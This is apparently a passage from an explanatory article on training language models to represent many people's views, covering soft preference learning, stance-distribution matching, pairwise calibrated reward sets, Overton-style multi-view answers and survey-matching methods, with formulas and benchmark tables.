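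The rewards must also reflect what people want. PALM's 6.8% shortfall is measured in ArmoRM's scores, and Rezk and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers was a poor guide to how well it steered a language model. The rabbit example is also a reason for caution. Kim and colleagues list its two rewards as "better" and "safe". If the weights are in that order, the model with all its weight on safety was among those that called killing rabbits for fun acceptable.

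Finally, each user has to end up with the right member of the portfolio. Finding it may be easier than estimating the user's full profile. In the example with models A, B and C, C is best for anyone whose weight on helpfulness is between 0.3 and 0.75, so a rough guess is enough for people in the middle. Mistakes can matter more at the ends, where someone who cares only about helpfulness gets 1 from A but 0.5 from B. Kim and colleagues suggest offering the portfolio as a menu of presets, which would let users choose for themselves if they can tell from a few sample answers which one suits them.

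## How can one model be trained to represent many views?

A provider that trains one model instead of a portfolio doesn't have to match each user with the right model, but it must decide how its one model should express different views. The model can give one view per answer, with each view appearing in a chosen proportion of answers, or it can present several views in the same answer. Ordinary preference training doesn't reliably produce either result, because it amplifies small majorities. Researchers have therefore proposed changes to the training objective, the reward and the way people use the finished model.

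### Setting variety separately

Soft preference learning, the method proposed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives variety and closeness to the starting model separate weights, $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \lambda_H\,H(\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)].$$

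Setting both weights to $\lambda$ gives back ordinary preference training. If there are two answers and a share $p$ of people prefer A, the optimum is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}/\lambda_H}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda_H}.$$

At $\lambda_H = 1$ the amplification disappears. On the earlier question, 60% of people prefer A but the starting model gives it only 1% of the time. Training with $\lambda_H = 1$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.1$ raises that to 49%, while ordinary training at $\lambda = 0.1$ raises it to 37%. If the starting model instead gives both answers equally often, training with $\lambda_H = 1$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.1$ produces A exactly 60% of the time, and ordinary training produces it 98% of the time.

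This proportionality holds only when there are two answers. In the car-free streets example, a model trained with $\lambda_H = 1$ still gives the compromise B 47% of the time, although only 30% of people put it first. The single reward model has merged the three groups' rankings, and adding entropy cannot separate them.

The ratio $\lambda_H/\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}$ works like a temperature applied to whole answers, which keeps the best answers the most likely. The usual sampling temperature flattens the probabilities for each word separately, which soon produces nonsense. If the chance that any given word is nonsensical rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 200-word answers without a nonsensical word falls from 82% to 13%.

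The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat preferences and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every other sampling method on six. On hard school maths problems, with 128 attempts per problem, it outperformed ordinary DPO by 10%, but DPO did better on easier problems. The best settings lay between ordinary training and full proportionality, because too much variety lowered quality.

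The method also doesn't control which views appear, because entropy counts distinct texts, not distinct views.

### Choosing the mix of views

Stance-distribution matching, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* introduces, counts views instead of texts. The developer specifies a target $q(s)$, the share of answers that should express each view $s$. If $p_\pi(s)$ is the share that actually do, training maximizes

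$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the new pluralism penalty. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the mix that ordinary training would produce, the best mix is

$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\lambda}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that any policy $\pi$ scores exactly $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})$ below the ordinary optimum on the ordinary objective. If every answer expresses one view, this divergence splits into a part for the mix of views and a part for the choice of answers within each view. The new penalty depends only on the mix, so the best policy keeps the ordinary optimum's relative probabilities within each view. For example, view B is argued for in the same way as before,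 but its frequency changes. The best mix $p$ minimizes $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which gives the weighted geometric average above.

Suppose ordinary training produces view A 95% of the time and view B 5%, and the target is 50/50. With $\kappa = \lambda$, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the odds for A fall from 19 to $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, which makes the mix 81/19. With $\kappa = 9\lambda$, the mix is 57/43. Matching the target exactly would worsen the ordinary objective by $0.83\lambda$.

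The penalty also stops a view from vanishing as reward gets stronger. Let $M(s)$ be the highest reward of any answer that expresses view $s$. If $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero while $\kappa$ stays fixed, the mix of views approaches one proportional to $q(s)\exp(M(s)/\kappa)$. Suppose the target is 50/50 and A's best answer scores 0.5 points higher than B's. Ordinary training would eliminate B, but with $\kappa = 1$, B keeps 38% of answers. With $\kappa = 0.1$, B keeps only 0.7%, so the theorem guarantees that a view survives, but not that it gets a fair share.

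Unlike the theorem, the practical version pools answers to all prompts that concern the same value, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take many samples. A language model decides which prompts are relevant and rates each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing views. Training then pushes the pooled ratings towards the target. A model could meet the target by always arguing for car-free streets and always against congestion charges. Its answers would look balanced overall, but nobody who asked about car-free streets would hear the other side. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider the pooled target arguably more natural, because what matters in use is how often views appear across different requests.

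The test so far is preliminary. In each of two runs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was rewarded for favouring one end of one cultural value, such as competition over cooperation, and for matching a target mix on a second value, such as attitudes to authority. The model moved to the rewarded end on the first value and closer to the target on the second. But the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the result, and the paper does not establish whether models trained this way stay steerable. It suggests combining the method with recognition training.

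### Who chooses the target?

The theorem takes the target as given, and the paper leaves the choice of targets to future work. That choice can have effects that are easy to miss. The paper's own two targets both spread answers evenly between the two sides but gave no weight to the neutral midpoint of the scale, so the training discouraged balanced answers.

For the car-free streets question, a developer could use the city's own split of 50%, 30% and 20%. That keeps the majority's advantage, but anyone can check the source. Equal thirds would give the smallest group more weight, but would reward anyone who got a fringe position listed as a separate view. A provider that operates nationally could use the country's split, but then the residents who have to live with the streets would count for very little. Technical analysis can't settle which split to use, but a published target would let people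 see and dispute the choice, which ordinary preference training doesn't.

### Taking the mix from people's votes

The votes in preference data could supply the mix instead. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $a_1,\dots,a_k$ that sum to one. The set is **pairwise calibrated** if, for every prompt and every pair of answers,

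$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathbf{1}\{r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\} = \text{share of people who prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2.$$

If 60% of people prefer the first answer, functions with 60% of the weight must rank it higher too. The method requires several people's votes on each pair, but not the voters' identities. Each function can then guide the training of its own model, so the result is a portfolio rather than a single model, with weights that specify how often the provider should use each member.

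A few reward functions are enough for the same reason that a small poll can describe a large country. If we draw $k$ people at random and use each person's preferences as a reward function, we can compare the share of the sample that prefers an answer with the share of the population that does. On a pair where a share $p$ of the population prefers the first answer, the expected squared gap between the two shares is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one draw must do as well as the average draw, so for a population of any size, there is a set of 25 functions with an average squared gap of at most 0.01 (equivalent to a gap of about 10 percentage points).

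Finding a good set is harder than proving that one exists. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even when given exact vote shares for a short list of answers. They therefore build the set one function at a time, fitting the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, and then refit the weights.

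Calibration on pairs doesn't fix how many people put each answer first. Both of these populations produce the pairwise votes of the car-free city, in which A ties with B, A beats C by 65 to 35, and B beats C by 80 to 20:

| Ranking | The city | Another population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 30% |
| B, A, C | 15% | 35% |
| B, C, A | 15% | 15% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 0% |

A is the first choice of 50% of people in the city but only 30% in the other population. A provider could learn the second set of rankings from the city's votes, calibrate it perfectly, and then argue for B half the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that only richer questions, such as asking people to pick their favourite of several answers, can remove this limit.

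The researchers tested the method on four datasets, using reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On all four, two to four reward functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that must pick a winner for each pair. Gains tapered off at around six functions. However, the single-function baseline is easy to beat because it effectively predicts 100% for one answer, so it does badly on every divided pair. Two functions that always disagreed would predict 50% everywhere and would still do better on any pair where the majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in one dataset and between 74% and 84% in the others. A harder test would use a single Bradley–Terry model, which can predict any percentage. The researchers also did not train a model for each reward function, and instead compared how the functions ranked existing answers.

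### A few views or one for each person?

Halpern and colleagues keep the set of reward functions small partly to save money and partly because small sets generalize better from limited data. Another reason is that a model fitted closely to each person could reinforce that person's biases, create echo chambers and make societies more polarized. A few shared reward functions still represent real disagreement without giving anyone a model built around their own opinions.

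That is an argument rather than a finding, and the method's details only partly support it. Offering only a few models limits how precisely each can be tailored to flatter its user, but it doesn't by itself expose anyone to another view. If users can choose among five models, someone can pick the most agreeable one and never see the other four's answers.

A calibrated set might also contain an extreme function that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with people far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. But the bound is loose: if the average squared gap starts at 0.01, one version of the theorem allows it to grow to 0.36, while predicting 50% for every pair keeps it to at most 0.25.

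### Should a user get a view drawn at random?

Once a provider has the right mix of views, the simplest way to use it is to draw one at random for each request. Halpern and colleagues list this as one option, alongside presenting several views and letting users choose. A random draw suits creative work, where variety is useful and nobody relies on the result. It suits advice much less well, because two people who ask the same question may get opposite recommendations, and neither can tell that another one was available.

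The best argument for drawing views is that it spreads a model's influence across different sides. A popular model that always argues for the same side could shift the opinions of millions of people in one direction. Drawing views protects public debate but does little for the individual, who still hears only one side. Halpern and colleagues themselves write that a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer on highly contested issues, though a model that refuses too often becomes less useful.

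The problem is worse for questions of fact, because a model that matches the population's views also repeats its misconceptions. Stance-distribution matching can exclude these questions, because its penalty applies only to prompts the judge marks as relevant. Soft preference learning increases variety on every prompt, which lowered accuracy in the maths tests when the model had only one attempt.

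But it isn't always clear which questions to leave out. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccination, where attitudes vary with trust in institutions, religion and experience even when the medical evidence is clear. Whether a vaccine is safe is a question of fact, unlike whether the state should require it. "Should I get it?" is only partly a question of fact. A model can often avoid the difficulty by describing opinions instead of speaking as someone who holds them. For example, it can truthfully report that a fifth of people distrust a vaccine, even if their reasons are mistaken.

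### Covering several views in one answer

An Overton answer shows every user every view, so which views a user sees doesn't depend on chance. One early method, Modular Pluralism (Feng et al., 2024), trains separate models on texts from different communities and has another model combine what they write. Each request therefore requires running several models.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single model to present several views without being asked for them. They use descriptions of social situations, each with at least five different reference perspectives. The model first learns from examples to list perspectives before summarizing them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it mainly for the share of reference perspectives that its list covers.

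To calculate that share, a similarity model compares each perspective in a model's answer with each reference. Matching every perspective to its closest reference could count the same reference more than once. Suppose a model answers the car-free streets question with "fewer cars make streets safer" and "children can cross without danger", and the references are street safety and access for shops. Both sentences are closest to street safety, so this method would count two successes.

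The researchers' procedure uses each perspective and each reference at most once. It first masks words that come from the question, since shared wording makes unrelated views look alike. It then accepts a perspective and a reference as a pair only if each is the other's best match and their similarity passes a threshold, removes both, and repeats. In the example, the procedure matches the first sentence to street safety. The only reference left for the second sentence is access for shops, and their similarity doesn't pass the threshold, so coverage is one half.

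A smaller reward encourages perspectives that differ from one another. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter model covered about as many references but repeated itself more, and its answers kept getting longer during training. Giving this reward the same weight as the coverage reward lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five references. Removing the one-to-one matching lowered it to 39.4.

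The table shows how well models' answers covered the reference perspectives, measured as the average probability (in per cent) that an answer implies a given perspective. It also shows scores on an adapted version of the OvertonScore benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| System | Reference perspectives | Adapted benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
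| Qwen3-8B after Overton training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several views | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model, but its lead over GPT-5.4 appears only on the kind of reference perspectives it was trained on and disappears on the outside benchmark. Asking a strong model for several views may therefore work just as well. A language model wrote the original reference perspectives, which people later reviewed, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lean towards the values of majority groups. The coverage tests don't show whether people who hold the views would feel represented by the answers, and the earlier comparison of automated and human OvertonScores is a reason not to assume they would.

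### Matching a surveyed population

Some users want to know what share of a population holds each view, for instance to estimate how a country would answer a new survey question. In this case, the model isn't giving anyone advice based on a randomly drawn view, and its estimate should include common misconceptions.

Modular Pluralism can represent many views by averaging the answers of its community models. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to check. Wu and colleagues add that using one model per community ignores disagreements within that community.

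Their own method, also called Demographic Pluralism, needs no training on survey answers. For each question, a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity matter in addition to age and gender. The method combines these traits into groups, takes the size of each group from public statistics, and writes several different perspectives for each group. For each perspective, a model estimates the probability of every survey answer. The method averages these estimates within each group and then across groups.

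Wu and colleagues tested it on questions from international surveys covering 131 countries. One comparison included a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues that fine-tunes models on real survey results. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances to the real answers on questions the fine-tuned models had not seen, so lower is better:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
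| Name the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on survey results | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism was the most consistent, but the best single result came from fine-tuning on real data. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 perform much worse than naming the country did, which suggests that the fine-tuning method didn't suit every model. The table is therefore weak evidence that prompting beats survey data in general.

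On questions where Wu and colleagues could check individual respondents' answers, writing several perspectives for each group instead of one reduced the distance for whole countries from 0.314 to 0.211 and for demographic groups from 0.381 to 0.267. Because the distance also fell for demographic groups, the improvement was not just errors cancelling out across a country. Some of it may still come from averaging, which makes overconfident guesses less extreme.

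The method usually worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted more. Wu and colleagues found that estimates for larger groups tended to have larger errors, so equal weights reduced the influence of the worst estimates. Because the improvement comes from the model's errors, it is no reason to give small groups as much say as large ones. The group sizes are also rough, because the method multiplies separate statistics as if traits such as age and religion were unrelated. A language model then removes combinations it rates as implausible, which may delete real minorities and reproduce stereotypes about the rest.

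### What training on percentages does to a model

Jo trained a small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, directly on the shares of people who gave each answer in US opinion surveys. If a share $p$ of people say yes and the model gives yes a probability $q$, the loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. A 60/40 split therefore teaches the model to answer 60/40, with no amplification.

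On questions it had not seen, the trained model's average Wasserstein distance to the real answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Using one adjusted temperature for all questions reduced the original model's distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the real answers. Training on one topic also improved the match on others in nearly every case. For example, training on questions about COVID-19 and politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

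Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud* that 100 people had answered, such as what people read besides books. On new questions, the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's fell by 0.07 but was still 0.67.

Both kinds of training had side effects. Survey training lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Family Feud* training raised those scores but made creative writing worse. The model cut off about a third of its short stories early and consistently told jokes without the punchline, probably because the training data had taught it to give very short answers. Larger models may be less affected, but a provider that wants both an accurate picture of public opinion and a good assistant may be safer using a separate model for the survey estimates.
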